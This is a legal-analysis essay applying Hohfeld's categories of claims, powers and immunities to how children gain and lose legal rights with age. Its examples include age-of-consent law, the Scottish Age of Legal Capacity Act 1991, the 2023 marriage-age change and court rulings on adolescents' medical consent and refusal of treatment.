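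Lord Hope, who dissented in the House of Lords, thought it disproportionate to convict a fifteen-year-old boy of rape on those facts when section 13 was available. But the girl's consent would not have been a defence under section 13 either, so she would still have had her claim under his approach. The judges agreed that G had a duty, though they disagreed about the name and seriousness of his offence.

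The girl's first account also suggests a reason for making the duty unconditional. If G's guilt had depended on whether she agreed, her evidence would probably have decided the trial, and she was too frightened to give it. The government argued that the offence was designed partly to spare children from having to give evidence.

Agreement can still affect the sentence. In *R v Corran* (2005), the Court of Appeal treated it as relevant to a young defendant's punishment. In *Attorney General's Reference No 29 of 2008 (Dixon)*, the same court gave no weight to the apparent consent of an eleven-year-old girl, because some children "need protection from themselves". Courts that consider agreement use it to judge how blameworthy the defendant was, and it does not affect whether he had a duty.

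The Supreme Court of Ohio faced the problem in *In re D.B.* (2011), which concerned two younger boys, D.B., aged twelve, and another aged eleven. Under an Ohio statute, sexual conduct with anyone under thirteen is rape, whether or not there was force. The two boys who testified for the prosecution said that D.B. had used either force or bargaining. The trial court could not find that he had used force, but it still held him delinquent under the statute. It committed him to custody for at least five years, but suspended the commitment and ordered probation and counselling.

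The Supreme Court reversed the decision. It reasoned that when both children are under thirteen, "each child is both an offender and a victim", and the statute gives prosecutors no guidance on which one to charge. Prosecutors had charged only D.B., although on the facts alleged the younger boy had broken the same rule. The court held that this violated due process, and all but one of the justices also held that it violated equal protection.

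The court said that the distinction between offender and victim "breaks down" in such a case, but each boy still owes the other a duty and has a claim against him. Similarly, two neighbours can each owe the other a duty to keep off his land, and if both trespass, each has wronged the other. The statute became unfair because prosecutors treated a mutual duty as if only one boy owed it. The court acknowledged that equal protection might favour charging both boys. That would have been more consistent, but it would have punished two children under a law written to protect them.

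The court removed the duty that this one clause had imposed on the boys towards each other, but it did not give them a power to consent. It stressed that children under thirteen cannot consent, and that a child of that age can still be guilty of rape if he uses force or threats, or impairs the other's judgement. An older person's duty to either boy remained unconditional. So the absence of an offence between two children does not show that either of them validly consented.

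Later Ohio courts have followed the decision. Court News Ohio reports that a juvenile judge relied on it to dismiss the charges against one boy, and then ordered treatment for both. The Ohio Court of Appeals (2024) quoted the holding in an appeal about another dismissed complaint.

### Partners close in age

Many legislatures have made exceptions for young couples of similar age, often known as "Romeo and Juliet" laws. Such an exception can remove the older partner's duty, as *D.B.* did for that clause, or give the younger partner a power to consent that applies only to people near her own age.

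Section 150.1 of Canada's Criminal Code is an example of the second design. The general age of consent is sixteen, but a person of fourteen or fifteen can validly consent to sexual activity with somebody less than five years older. This exception does not apply if the older person is in a position of trust or authority over the younger one, if the younger person depends on the older one, or if the relationship is exploitative. A fifteen-year-old therefore has the legal power to consent in relation to some people but not others.

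LexisNexis' *Sexual offences* explains that in English law, consent is no defence where someone under eighteen has sexual relations with an adult family member or a person in a position of trust. At sixteen, a girl can give effective consent to most people but not to her teacher. On Hohfeld's analysis, an entitlement held against the world is really many separate relations, so a young person can gain the power to consent towards different people at different ages.

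Goodwin (2013), in *Law's Limits*, argues that American exceptions are too narrow because they cover older teenagers but not young adolescents. Her main example is J.L., a fourteen-year-old boy in South Dakota who had sex with his twelve-year-old girlfriend. They were fifteen months apart in age. The courts treated the relationship as consensual in the ordinary sense but held that he had committed first-degree rape, and the state's Supreme Court remarked that he would apparently have to register as a sex offender for life. According to Goodwin, a man who raped an adult woman could have come off the register after ten years.

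This is a strong objection to the register, but less clearly one to the girl's claim. A state could keep a rule that children of twelve cannot consent and still deal with a boy of fourteen through counselling or the family courts. Baroness Hale thought such protective action, for either child or both, would often suit these cases better than prosecution.

### Civil courts that counted the minor's consent

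A person who commits a crime against someone can usually be sued for it too, but civil courts in some American states have counted a minor's consent to sex against a claim for damages, even though the criminal courts ignored that consent. *A Bee Line in the Wrong Direction* (Drobac, 2011) traces New York's rule to *Barton v. Bee Line* (1933). Grace Barton, aged fifteen, said that a bus driver had raped her, and the driver said she had consented. New York at the time prohibited sex with any girl under eighteen. A jury awarded her $3,000, but the trial judge set the award aside as excessive if she had consented. The appeal court did not want to see her "rewarded for her indiscretion" and went further, holding that a girl who consented, knowing the nature of the act, could not recover any damages.

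The two rules are consistent. If the driver owed one duty to the public and another to Grace Barton, her consent could cancel the duty to her but not the one to the public, just as Y could wrong Z by eating X's salad. In effect, New York gave a girl of fifteen the power to waive her own claim, a power she would not have in criminal law until she was eighteen.

Whether she should have had that power depends on why the criminal law disregarded her consent. The 1933 court thought the statute protected female virtue and saved society from promiscuity, and on that view her own claim could be treated separately. Modern courts tend to assume that a girl of fifteen is not yet able to judge what she is agreeing to. If that is the reason, it applies equally when she sues. It would be odd to disregard her consent when the state prosecutes the man but rely on it when she seeks damages from him.

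Courts in other states have also let employers use a young person's consent as a defence. In *Sex and the Workplace*, Drobac (2004) surveyed American cases about the sexual harassment of adolescents at work and found that courts had allowed this defence in about half of the common-law claims. Some states may have changed their rules since.

Drobac proposed making a minor's consent to sex with an adult at work voidable, as contracts with minors usually are. The young person could leave her consent in place, or cancel it afterwards and sue. She would hold a power to undo her own waiver, and the adult would have no immunity against it. Leaving someone unsure for years whether he had wronged another person would normally be unfair, but an adult whose conduct was a crime in any case has little ground to complain. A more serious difficulty is that voidable consent counts as valid until she cancels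 it, and a girl who is still attached to the man, or afraid of him, may never do so.

### Protection and the young person's own freedom

Age-of-consent laws deal much more with what other people must not do to adolescents than with what adolescents may choose for themselves. Goodwin objects that the laws fail to distinguish willing intimacy between teenagers from rape, and that under strict liability the courts decide only whether sex took place. She also criticises some feminist writing for treating adolescent girls only as potential victims who cannot consent and have no desire of their own. In England, a fifteen-year-old girl has a claim against her boyfriend and a duty towards him, and the statute gives her no power to change either.

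Research on development gives Goodwin's point some support. Drobac reports that adolescents reason better in familiar situations than in stressful ones, and infers that sheltering them from all experience could hold back their development. But she also cites evidence that the parts of the brain involved in planning and controlling impulses keep maturing into the twenties. She concludes that adolescents should be able to make decisions and still have legal protection when those decisions turn out badly. A legislature can't set the age of consent from the brain research alone, since that research would count against eighteen almost as much as against sixteen.

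The usual reply to Goodwin starts from unequal power. Drobac describes a forty-year-old cinema manager who befriended a fifteen-year-old employee and told her, falsely, that he had a brain tumour and might not live long. When she was sixteen she agreed to sex, and he promoted her to a job in the secluded projection room. He controlled her work and much of what she believed about him. A power to waive her claim would have added little to her freedom and would have given him a defence. If an adult's duty is unconditional, he gains nothing in law by persuading a young person to agree.

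This reply is convincing about adults, but Goodwin's case rests mainly on couples like J.L. and his girlfriend. Because a power can be held towards some people and not others, a legislature can accept much of both arguments by letting adolescents consent to partners near their own age while keeping the duty on adults unconditional. The legislature would still have to deal with pressure between young people. Baroness Hale observed that early sex is not necessarily less harmful because the other person is young, and both the girl in G's case and the younger boy in *D.B.* described being forced. When English prosecutors decide whether to charge a young defendant, they already have to consider whether he used threats, deception or manipulation, and a close-in-age rule could make the validity of consent depend on the same facts.

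## Legal powers and the competence they require

Age rules on wills, contracts and sexual consent withhold powers from the young, and the usual defence is that young people cannot use those powers well. People defend age limits on driving and drinking in the same way, although those limits withhold liberties. Cowden (2012), in *Capacity, claims and children's rights*, calls this reasoning the argument from incompetence. She examines Hohfeld's four entitlements and concludes that only powers require the holder to be competent.

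### Cowden's argument

A claim depends on what other people must do, and an immunity depends on what they have no power to do. A baby's claim to life consists in other people's duty not to kill her, so her own abilities make no difference. If the government has no power to take a field without paying for it, the owner has an immunity even if he is four years old, ill or asleep.

A liberty concerns the holder's own acts, but having one means only that the holder has no duty to refrain from them. Cowden gives the example of a person confined to bed with a broken leg, who is still at liberty to walk down the street. By the same reasoning, she says, a baby has that liberty before it can walk.

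Powers also concern the holder's own acts, and here Cowden thinks that being unable to act does matter. A power is an ability to change somebody's position, so a person who cannot perform the act that would change it lacks the power. A patient in a coma cannot decide to waive her rights, so she has no power to waive them, but she still has the rights. If somebody beat her into the coma, she has a claim against assault, and someone else may enforce it for her.

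The premise about powers is partly true by definition, since Hohfeld used the word only for changes that follow from facts under somebody's control. But such control can take little skill. A child of three can make a mark on a piece of paper, and the law determines whether that mark sells a house. Cowden allows for this by distinguishing factual competence from legal authority. Her example is a licensed driver with a broken arm, who has the authority to drive but can't. This fits liberties better than powers, because by her own argument he is still at liberty to drive. An English girl of seventeen who writes out a will is a clearer example, because she has all the skill needed to make a will but no legal power to make one.

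### Capacity, competence and ableness

Cowden distinguishes competence, the ability to do something now, from capacity, the potential to gain that ability, although everyday English treats the two words as near synonyms. A student who has never studied Russian lacks the competence to speak it but has the capacity, because he could learn, while a turtle has neither competence nor capacity. Ableness, a term she takes from the philosopher Peter Morriss, is competence together with the opportunity to use it. A woman who is competent to marry but has nobody to marry therefore lacks ableness.

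Cowden's doctoral thesis, *Do Children Have Rights?* (2012), includes a chapter written with Joanne Lau that defines ableness, competence and capacity and applies the definitions to driving. A person has ableness if she would probably succeed if she tried in her actual circumstances. She has competence if she would probably succeed given every resource and opportunity, and capacity if she would probably succeed given the training and experience as well.

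| Person | What they still need in order to drive | What they have |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed driver with a car | Nothing | Ableness |
| Licensed driver without a car | A car | Competence |
| Sixteen-year-old who has had no lessons | Training, a licence and a car | Capacity |
| Toddler learning to stand | To grow up first | Latent capacity |

They also point out that competence is always competence at a particular task. A child who plays "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" perfectly may be unable to play the "Moonlight" Sonata. This gives lawmakers a reason to set different ages for different powers, because a child who understands what it means to buy a bus ticket may not understand a mortgage.

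The chapter weakens Cowden's coma example. Cowden and Lau say that a sleeping English speaker is still competent in English because she would succeed in using it if she were awake. If we may imagine the sleeper awake, it is unclear why we may not imagine the coma patient awake too. One could answer that a sleeper wakes when shaken, but that makes the difference one of degree. The law certainly does not treat people as losing their power to make a will every night. Holding a power seems to require a general ability to exercise it, which can survive some periods when the holder can't.

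Statutes use these words in other ways. In Scottish legislation, a young person's "legal capacity" to make a contract is the power to make one. In English law on mental capacity, an adult who has capacity is able to make the decision in question, which Cowden would call competence. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, warns that in continental legal systems "legal capacity" has traditionally meant the status of being able to hold rights at all, which even infants have. A writer who moves between these senses can easily conclude that a child who lacks competence lacks rights.

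### Holding an entitlement and being granted it

Cowden's premise that a liberty needs no competence is compatible with the law requiring people to pass a test before they may drive. The premise concerns what it takes to hold a liberty, whereas Parliament has to decide whether to grant one. Parliament could give toddlers the liberty to drive, and they would then hold it. The reason not to is that a toddler who tried to drive could hurt someone. A baby's inability to walk endangers nobody, so no law takes away its liberty to walk down the street.

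The same distinction applies to the other entitlements. Anyone can hold a claim, but a lawmaker may see no point in imposing a duty on others if the holder could not benefit. Cowden thinks this limits which rights children have. Anyone can also hold an immunity, but a legislature may wait until a girl can make sensible medical decisions before it denies others the power to override them. The holder of a power needs some competence to exercise it at all, and lawmakers usually demand more before they grant it.

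A child's inability to use an entitlement therefore shows that she lacks it only if the entitlement is a power. Even when she can use an entitlement, she may not hold it, as the example of the girl with the will shows.

Cowden and Lau count a driving licence as an external condition, along with the car. This is reasonable for their purposes, but it obscures a difference between liberties and powers, which is that the law supplies part of the ability to exercise a power. A man who has lost his licence can still drive home illegally, but a person without the power to marry can't marry illegally, because whatever she does at the ceremony, she won't be married afterwards.

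Lawmakers who want to grant a power only to the competent can test each person or use age as a proxy. In her thesis, Cowden compares a fixed age to a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, which has to be set somewhere, even though 50 is no more significant than 49 or 51. She thinks that wrongly denying a well-informed seventeen-year-old the vote usually does little harm, since they can normally vote next time. But a girl under sixteen who understands contraception and means to have sex may suffer greatly if a rule presumes that she doesn't understand it, so in such cases Cowden favours assessing the individual. Individual testing isn't always practical, however, since a shop could hardly examine every child who wanted to buy a comic.

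### Changing duties and choosing what to do

Giesinger borrows David Owens's distinction between normative powers and the ordinary freedom to choose. A normative power has a right or a duty as its object, while ordinary choices have what Owens calls "non-normative objects", such as whether to have children. For example, a patient exercises a normative power when she agrees to have her teeth whitened, because she intends to release the dentist from his duty and communicates that intention to him.

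Whether someone has waived a claim does not depend on what she wants. In Giesinger's example, someone gives another person permission to telephone in the middle of the night but does not want the call. The caller does nothing wrong by telephoning, however annoying it is. Similarly, a child may be quite happy for a friend to play with her toy, but if she has given no sign of it, she has not yet waived her claim.

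Giesinger lists leaving a job as an ordinary choice, although it usually involves both a choice and the use of a legal power. The employee chooses to stop going to work, and uses the power by giving notice, which ends the duty to turn up. Someone who stays at home without giving notice has not used that power, and is in breach of contract.

A child needs to understand traffic to walk to school alone, but to waive a claim she must understand that the other person will no longer be wronging her, and roughly what he may do next. Giesinger describes two accounts of why the law should require competence to waive claims. On the first, competent people should control their own rights because they generally know best what is good for them. On the second, we owe respect to their decisions whether or not those decisions are good for them. The accounts differ when a competent adult consents to something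 plainly harmful, since only the first gives anyone a reason to intervene. Both permit the law to deny a power to a child who does not understand what she is giving up, and both permit limited powers where she does, such as letting a six-year-old lend her bicycle long before she could sensibly sell it.

### Proxy powers

Kurki calls infants passive legal persons because they hold rights but need other people to administer them. A baby who inherits a house has an owner's claims against trespassers, but she can't rent out the house, sell it or sue anybody. If nobody else could do these things for her, owning the house would be worth much less to her.

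If a parent consents to a child's operation, the surgeon does not wrong the child by operating, just as if a patient had consented for herself. Giesinger thinks this leaves children in a weaker position than adults even when both have the same rights, because someone else may waive a child's rights for her. Parents hold such proxy powers only for the child's benefit, which reduces that risk.

The *Children (Scotland) Act 1995* sets such limits. Section 1 lists a parent's responsibilities, which include acting as the child's legal representative, but only so far as this is practicable and in the child's interests. Section 2 gives parents rights "in order to enable" them to fulfil those responsibilities. The representative can act only where the child is incapable of acting or consenting for herself, so this power shrinks as she gains powers of her own, and it ends when she turns sixteen.

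Parents who manage a child's property must act as a reasonable and prudent person would on his own behalf. When they stop managing it, they are liable to account to the child for what they did with it, but they owe nothing for money properly spent on her welfare. If an executor holds more than £20,000 that would otherwise go to a parent to manage for a child, the Act requires him to ask a court official, the Accountant of Court, what to do with it. The Accountant can let the parent have the money on condition that the parent spends no capital without approval.

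Parents must also let the child express a view on any major decision, and take account of it, unless they are satisfied that she can't form one. If they ignore this duty and sell her land to a buyer who acts in good faith, nobody can challenge the sale on that ground alone. The parents had the power to sell the land but not the liberty to sell it without consulting her, like Hohfeld's landowner who had promised not to sell to Z.

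Some proxy powers have their own age threshold. Under section 5, anyone aged sixteen or over who has care of a child, outside school, may consent to medical treatment for the child if the child cannot consent to it and they don't know that a parent would refuse. A girl who turns sixteen can therefore agree to stitches for the little brother she is minding, which means that she gains a power over his claims and he comes under a new liability.

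Scholars disagree about whose power this is. The legal theorist Hamish Ross argues that it belongs to the child and that the parent only exercises it. Giesinger replies that a child who controls nothing has little sovereignty over her rights. The answer makes little practical difference to age thresholds, since on either view the young person takes over the decision from the parent.

### Why nobody votes for a child

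The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not let anyone make voting decisions on another person's behalf. Section 27 rules out proxy consent to sex, marriage and the placement of a child for adoption by an agency. Most financial decisions have no such exclusion, and a court can even make a will for an adult who lacks capacity, though not for anyone under eighteen.

British electors can appoint a proxy, who is supposed to vote as the elector asks. A parent voting on a baby's behalf would have to choose the candidate. The demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents should do this, so that politicians would take more notice of children's interests.

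One objection to giving parents an extra vote to cast for their child is that a vote changes other people's positions as well as the child's, whereas a parent's proxy powers exist for the child's sake. Another is that nobody could enforce the parent's duty to vote in the child's interest. A father who sells his daughter's shares can be made to account for the money, but under a secret ballot nobody can find out whether he voted for the party that was better for her or the one he liked. The second objection is hard to meet because the secrecy that protects adult voters would also protect a parent who misused the extra vote.

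Adults face no test of competence for voting. According to the official notes on the *Electoral Administration Act 2006*, section 73 abolished a common-law rule, dating back to at least the eighteenth century, under which a person's mental state could bar them from voting. A man with severe dementia therefore faces no legal bar, although he may be unable to choose a candidate and nobody is allowed to choose one for him. On Cowden's account, he probably lacks the power to vote. A well-informed girl of twelve is able to choose a candidate but lacks the power to vote because of her age.

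Cowden describes staying away from the polling station as waiving the right to vote, which confuses a power with a claim. An elector who stays at home leaves her power to vote unused but releases nobody from a duty, and the polling staff must still give her a ballot paper if she changes her mind before the polls close.

### The Scottish Act of 1991

Scots law once divided the young into pupils and minors. A girl was a pupil until twelve and a boy until fourteen, and a guardian performed all legal acts for a pupil. Minors, who were older than pupils but under eighteen, needed consent for most transactions if they had a guardian. The Scottish Law Commission's *Report on the Legal Capacity and Responsibility of Minors and Pupils* (1987) found the results hard to defend. A girl of thirteen whose parents had both died could make contracts alone, while her friend with living parents strictly needed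 consent for even the smallest cash purchase. An adult who dealt with a minor had to find out whether the minor was married, lived independently or had a guardian.

The Commission wanted a law that protected young people from their immaturity without restricting them unnecessarily, that was fair to the adults who dealt with them, and that people could understand. The *Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991* that followed gives people the power to enter into any transaction at sixteen. It makes most transactions by anyone younger void, but exceptions give children some powers earlier. "Transaction" includes contracts, wills, lawsuits, acting as a trustee and any consent that has legal effect.

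| Power | Minimum age | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday transactions | None | People of that age and in those circumstances commonly make them, and the terms are not unreasonable |
| Consenting to one's own medical treatment | None | A doctor attending the child thinks she can understand its nature and possible consequences |
| Instructing a solicitor in a civil matter, and suing | None | A general understanding of what this means, which the law presumes from twelve |
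| Making a will | 12 | None |
| Consenting to one's own adoption | 12 | None |
| Any other transaction | 16 | Until she is 21, she can ask a court to set aside a harmful one made before 18 |

The medical rule requires a test of the child's understanding, as Cowden would recommend where mistakes have serious consequences. For everyday transactions, the test applies to the bargain. A boy of eight can buy a comic at the usual price because boys of eight commonly do, and nobody has to ask how much he understands.

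Claims and duties are outside the scheme. The Act does not prevent anyone under sixteen from "receiving or holding any right, title or interest", which agrees with Cowden's view that claims need no competence. Nor does it change their responsibility for crimes and civil wrongs. The Act also lets a parent under sixteen exercise parental rights over her own child, so a fifteen-year-old mother may be able to act for her baby in matters where she cannot yet act for herself.

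Children can make a valid will at twelve in Scotland but must wait until eighteen in England. The two legislatures chose different ages for granting the power, even though children mature at much the same rate in both countries. There is a fair case for the Scottish rule, because a will takes effect only at death and its maker can change it until then, so a foolish one does the child little harm.

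For people aged sixteen and seventeen, the Act replaces the protection of having no power with a power to ask a court to set a transaction aside. Suppose a girl of seventeen in Perth sells a car worth £6,000 to a dealer for £1,000. The sale is valid, but she can have it set aside if a reasonably prudent adult in her circumstances would not have made it, and if it has caused or is likely to cause her substantial prejudice. The dealer is under a liability until she turns twenty-one, three years after she becomes an adult, and then he gains an immunity. Drobac proposed a similar arrangement for young people's sexual consent at work.

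She can give him the immunity earlier by ratifying the sale after she turns eighteen, if she knows she could have challenged it. She loses the chance to challenge it if she lied about her age to get him to agree. She also cannot use this procedure to undo a will, a medical consent or a transaction in the course of her own business. Two of these exceptions are easy to explain, since she can revoke a will without a court's help and no court can undo an operation.

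The power to escape a contract can disadvantage the young person too. Dealers may avoid customers who can later change their minds, which makes the power to contract less useful. The Act reduces this problem by letting both sides ask a court to approve the deal in advance, but the court must refuse if a prudent adult would not make it. Few people would go to court over a second-hand car, so the procedure probably helps most with houses and large inheritances.

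### Withdrawing the power to marry

Legislatures can also take a power away from an age group that has had it. JURIST's *Legal age of marriage increases from 16 to 18* (2023) reports that until 2023, people aged sixteen or seventeen in England and Wales could marry with parental consent. The parents could not marry on their child's behalf, so their consent was not a proxy power. A marriage that took place without their consent was usually valid, although somebody would normally have had to make a false declaration first.

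The *Marriage and Civil Partnership (Minimum Age) Act 2022*, in force since 27 February 2023, removed the parental-consent route and made any marriage under eighteen void. Sandberg and Griffiths (2022), in *The Marriage and Civil Partnership (Minimum Age) Act 2022*, trace the Act to a private member's bill by Sajid Javid and Pauline Latham. Existing marriages remained valid, so a girl of seventeen who had married the week before was still married. She kept the rights and duties she had acquired by marrying, even though she no longer had the power to marry.

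The Act also placed a duty on other people by making it an offence to do anything for the purpose of causing a child to marry before eighteen, even without coercion or deception. The College of Policing's *Child marriage and civil partnership for 16-to-17-year-olds is now prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as seven years in prison.

Parliament could have made either change without the other. If it had only withdrawn the power, a family could still have held a religious ceremony with no legal effect and sent the girl to live with her husband. The new offence covers such ceremonies, according to a government announcement republished by Wired-Gov. If Parliament had only created the offence, the parents might have gone to prison while their daughter remained married and had to go to court to end the marriage.

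In February 2023, seventeen-year-olds lost the power to marry with parental consent, although they were no less competent than before. JURIST explains that the change was meant to prevent forced marriage. The old safeguard depended on parents using their consent for the child's benefit, and it failed when the parents were arranging the marriage. Prosecutors had also needed to show coercion, which could require a girl to give evidence against her own family.

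This protection burdens couples who truly want to marry at seventeen. They can live together, and at sixteen they can consent to sex, but they cannot gain the legal status of spouses until they are both eighteen. The loss lasts two years at most, and Cowden's point about elections applies, since most of those who have to wait will get another chance. The loss is greater for someone who is dying, or whose religion forbids her to live with a man outside marriage.

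The offence may also reach further than its purpose requires. It makes no exception for young couples, so it appears to cover a seventeen-year-old boy who persuades his girlfriend of the same age to go through a religious wedding. A prosecutor would have little reason to charge him, but the boy would be relying on the prosecutor's discretion, as fifteen-year-old couples do under the Sexual Offences Act.

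## Immunities gained and lost with age

A seventeen-year-old girl in England is too young to marry, but she can consent to an operation on her kidney, and her parents can't veto it. If she refuses the operation, a court can authorise the surgeon to operate anyway, but once she turns eighteen, her refusal is final.

Consenting to medical treatment and refusing it involve different kinds of entitlement, though people usually describe them as two rights, one acquired at sixteen and the other at eighteen. Every patient has, from birth, a claim that others not operate on her without authority. She uses a power when she consents, because she releases the surgeon from his duty not to operate, but she needs no power to refuse, since refusing leaves that duty in place. Her refusal is final only if she also has an immunity, meaning that nobody else can release him. She can have this immunity against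 her mother without having it against a judge.

### Consent at sixteen and earlier

Under section 8 of the *Family Law Reform Act 1969*, a sixteen-year-old's consent to surgical, medical or dental treatment is "as effective as it would be if he were of full age". The doctor does not also need a parent's consent. The patient's parents cannot overrule the patient's consent, although a court can.

The Act left open whether anyone under sixteen could consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under that age, challenged the lawfulness of government guidance that let doctors, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraceptives to girls under sixteen without their parents' knowledge. The House of Lords decided against her by three to two in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). Lord Fraser thought it verged on the absurd to say that a fifteen-year-old could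 not consent to having a broken arm set. Under the ruling, a child under sixteen can consent if she has enough understanding and intelligence to know what the treatment involves. Lawyers call such a child Gillick competent.

How much a child has to understand to consent to treatment depends on the treatment. Lord Scarman expected a girl to understand the medical advice, the moral and family questions, the emotional impact of pregnancy and the risks to her health before she could consent to contraception. He took from Blackstone the idea that parents have power over a child so that they can carry out their duties to the child, and concluded that the power lasts only as long as the child needs it. He thought a fixed age would be artificial because growing up is continuous.

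Gillick competence gives a child less power over other decisions than over medical treatment. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2025) describes *Re S*, in which a boy asked the High Court to bring about his return from Ghana. Everyone accepted that he was Gillick competent. In the Court of Appeal, Sir Andrew McFarlane said that the *Gillick* decision has direct legal effect only on consent to medical treatment. A judge had to consider the boy's wishes about where he should live, and might give them a good deal of weight, but the boy's maturity did not give him the power to decide.

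### Who else can authorise treatment

Mrs Gillick wanted a veto over her daughters' treatment. A parent might instead want to authorise treatment that a competent daughter refuses. Lord Scarman wrote that the parent's right to decide on treatment "terminates" once the child fully understands what is proposed. Taken literally, this would mean a girl gained an immunity against her parents at the same moment as the power to consent.

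The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in two cases summarised in Hawkins and Curtice's *Consent in minors*. *Re R* (1991) concerned a girl of fifteen with psychosis who refused medication while she seemed rational. The local authority, acting as her parent, thought her competent and withdrew its consent. Lord Donaldson held that a competent child could consent to treatment, but that her refusal did not stop a doctor from treating her with consent from a parent or the court.

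*Re W* (1992) extended this to a sixteen-year-old girl with anorexia who did not want to move to a specialist hospital. Her case fell under section 8, but the judges held that either the court or someone with parental responsibility could authorise what she had refused, as The Independent's *Court can order medical treatment for minor* (1992) reported. Lord Donaldson compared consent to a flak jacket that protects the doctor from being sued. The doctor needs only one, and can get it from the patient, a parent or the court.

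Lord Donaldson relied on the last part of section 8, which preserves any consent that would have been effective without the Act, to show that the parents of a child over sixteen could still consent on the child's behalf. In *Gillick*, Lord Fraser had used the same words to show that a child under sixteen might be able to consent. Both readings are reasonable, since the section doesn't specify whose consent it preserves.

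The table shows whose authority is enough for a doctor to treat a patient in England.

| Patient | Her own consent | A parent's consent if she refuses | A court order if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, does not understand the treatment | Not enough | Enough, within limits | Enough |
| 15, Gillick competent | Enough | Enough for Lord Donaldson, but not for Lord Scarman | Enough |
| 16 or 17, able to decide | Enough | Enough for Lord Donaldson | Enough |
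| 18, able to decide | Enough | Not enough | Not enough |

(Even an adult's immunity has a gap, because the Mental Health Act 1983 allows compulsory treatment for mental disorder.)

The parents' column is the least certain. The courts themselves authorised the treatment in *Re R* and *Re W*, so the judges did not have to settle what parents could do. A careful hospital will usually go to court before relying on a parent's consent to treat an unwilling sixteen-year-old.

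With younger children, a hospital may go to court when it doesn't need to. Mr Justice McKendrick (2025), in *Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust v LH*, considered a ten-year-old boy with a rare cancer who had stopped chemotherapy after three of fourteen cycles. The boy could no longer feel the lump, so he believed the cancer had gone, and when an ambulance came he barricaded himself in his bedroom. With treatment he had about a 70 per cent chance of surviving five years, and without it he would very probably die. Both parents agreed to the hospital's plan, which allowed staff to use force to bring him in and keep him there for up to twenty-two weeks. The judge held that their consent was enough. The parents had the power to waive the boy's claim against being restrained.

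### Refused blood transfusions

Most of the recent cases concern Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids them to accept blood. The Court of Appeal heard two together in 2021. The patients were aged sixteen years and eight months, and seventeen years and five months (Granet, *Jehovah’s Witnesses and blood transfusions for 16- and 17-year-olds*, 2021). E, the younger, agreed to an operation for appendicitis but refused blood. Judges had found both patients competent but declared that doctors could lawfully transfuse them to prevent death or serious injury (39 Essex Chambers, *E & F (Minors)*, 2021), though neither needed blood in the end.

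The Court of Appeal dismissed both appeals. It held that a court must decide according to the young person's welfare, in which the two main factors are "the preservation of life and personal autonomy". A mature adolescent's refusal carries weight, but the law does not presume that it should prevail.

In 2024 a refusal did prevail. J, a Jehovah's Witness aged seventeen years and seven months, needed surgery on a blocked kidney but refused blood, saying he would feel "violated" by a transfusion. The surgeon had done more than 190 similar operations and could not remember giving a transfusion in any of them. Mr Justice Cobb (2024), in *Re J (Blood Transfusion)*, found the decision "extremely finely balanced" but refused to authorise a transfusion, even to save J's life; the operation went well.

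Neither J nor E had an immunity, even though only J's refusal stood. The judge had the same power over J as other judges had over E, but chose not to use it because he thought that letting J's decision stand was in J's best interests. He noted that six months later he would have had no jurisdiction to interfere. J had also signed an advance decision, a document refusing particular treatment in case he could not speak for himself later, but nobody under eighteen can make a binding one.

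The judge did not remove J's power to consent. J could still change his mind before the operation and agree to blood, and the doctors could then give it to him if they thought he needed it.

Courts elsewhere have also overridden refusals. In Scotland, a health board asked for permission to transfuse a 14-year-old girl if her life was at risk after surgery. Scottish Legal News' *Judge backs doctors over teen’s refusal of blood transfusion on religious grounds* reports that Lady Tait granted it in the girl's best interests, while giving "appropriate weight to her views". In February 2026 the Irish High Court authorised transfusions as a last resort for a 16-year-old girl who was 37 weeks pregnant. Her parents supported her refusal, according to Irish Legal News' *Court authorises blood transfusion for 16-year-old pregnant Jehovah’s Witness* (2026), so only the court could give the doctors permission.

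An English case from the same year goes further, because the patient had agreed to treatment. GH, a fifteen-year-old girl with leukaemia, at first doubted that she needed more treatment, but accepted a painful cell therapy once she knew that the alternative was death. The hospital still asked the court to declare the treatment in her best interests, in case she withdrew her consent. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) records that Mr Justice Keehan agreed, partly to support her decision and partly because the treatment had to continue uninterrupted once it began. He also wrote her a letter explaining his decision.

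An adult who consents to treatment can usually stop it by changing her mind, which restores the doctors' duty not to touch her. GH could still change her mind, but the doctors would already have a judge's ruling that the treatment should go ahead. The report's editors observe that courts supervise a child's consent as well as her refusal, and that lawyers still struggle to explain why.

### Immunities that arrive before eighteen

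A young person gains some immunities before eighteen. In *Re D* (2019), the Supreme Court held by three to two that parents cannot consent to living arrangements that deprive a child of sixteen or seventeen of her liberty. The boy with cancer had no such immunity at ten. Lady Hale thought the same reasoning would protect younger children from unusual confinement, but the other judges did not give a view. A young person gains another immunity at seventeen, when courts can no longer make a new care order for her.

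Both ages mattered in *Re G*, another 2025 case in the Chambers' reports. G, a seventeen-year-old estranged from his parents, had repeatedly threatened to harm himself. He was living on a hospital ward although he no longer needed to be there. His local council wanted to take him by force to a placement he had rejected and keep him there for six months. He was too old for a care order, and the Children Act 1989 prevents a court from using its general power over children to make a child live in council accommodation. G had consented to live in such accommodation until then, and Mrs Justice Henke held that he was free to withdraw his consent, even if that left him in need of housing.

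If G had needed a transfusion to survive, the same judge could have authorised it over his objection. The outcome is odd, given the real danger that he would harm himself. It follows from the wording of one statute, not from any general view of what seventeen-year-olds can decide.

### Is consent worth having without a final refusal?

The usual defence of the English rule is that a refusal can end a patient's life before she is old enough to reconsider it. In *Re W*, Lord Justice Nolan said that the court has a duty to ensure, so far as it can, that children survive to eighteen, after which they may do as they like with their lives. Feinberg's rights in trust work in the same way, since other people protect the child's future freedom by limiting what she, or anyone else, can do to it now.

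There is also a practical reason to treat consent differently from refusal. A patient who foolishly consents can still only receive treatment that a doctor is willing to give, but there would be no check on a foolish refusal if the court could not override it.

*Re E* (1990) shows how the rule can work out. A fifteen-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia, whose parents shared his faith, refused blood transfusions. Mr Justice Ward authorised them, saying that a court should be "very slow to allow an infant to martyr himself". The boy refused blood again after turning eighteen, and died. The court's decision can be seen as giving him time to make the choice as an adult, or as making him live for years with treatment he thought sinful before he reached the same decision.

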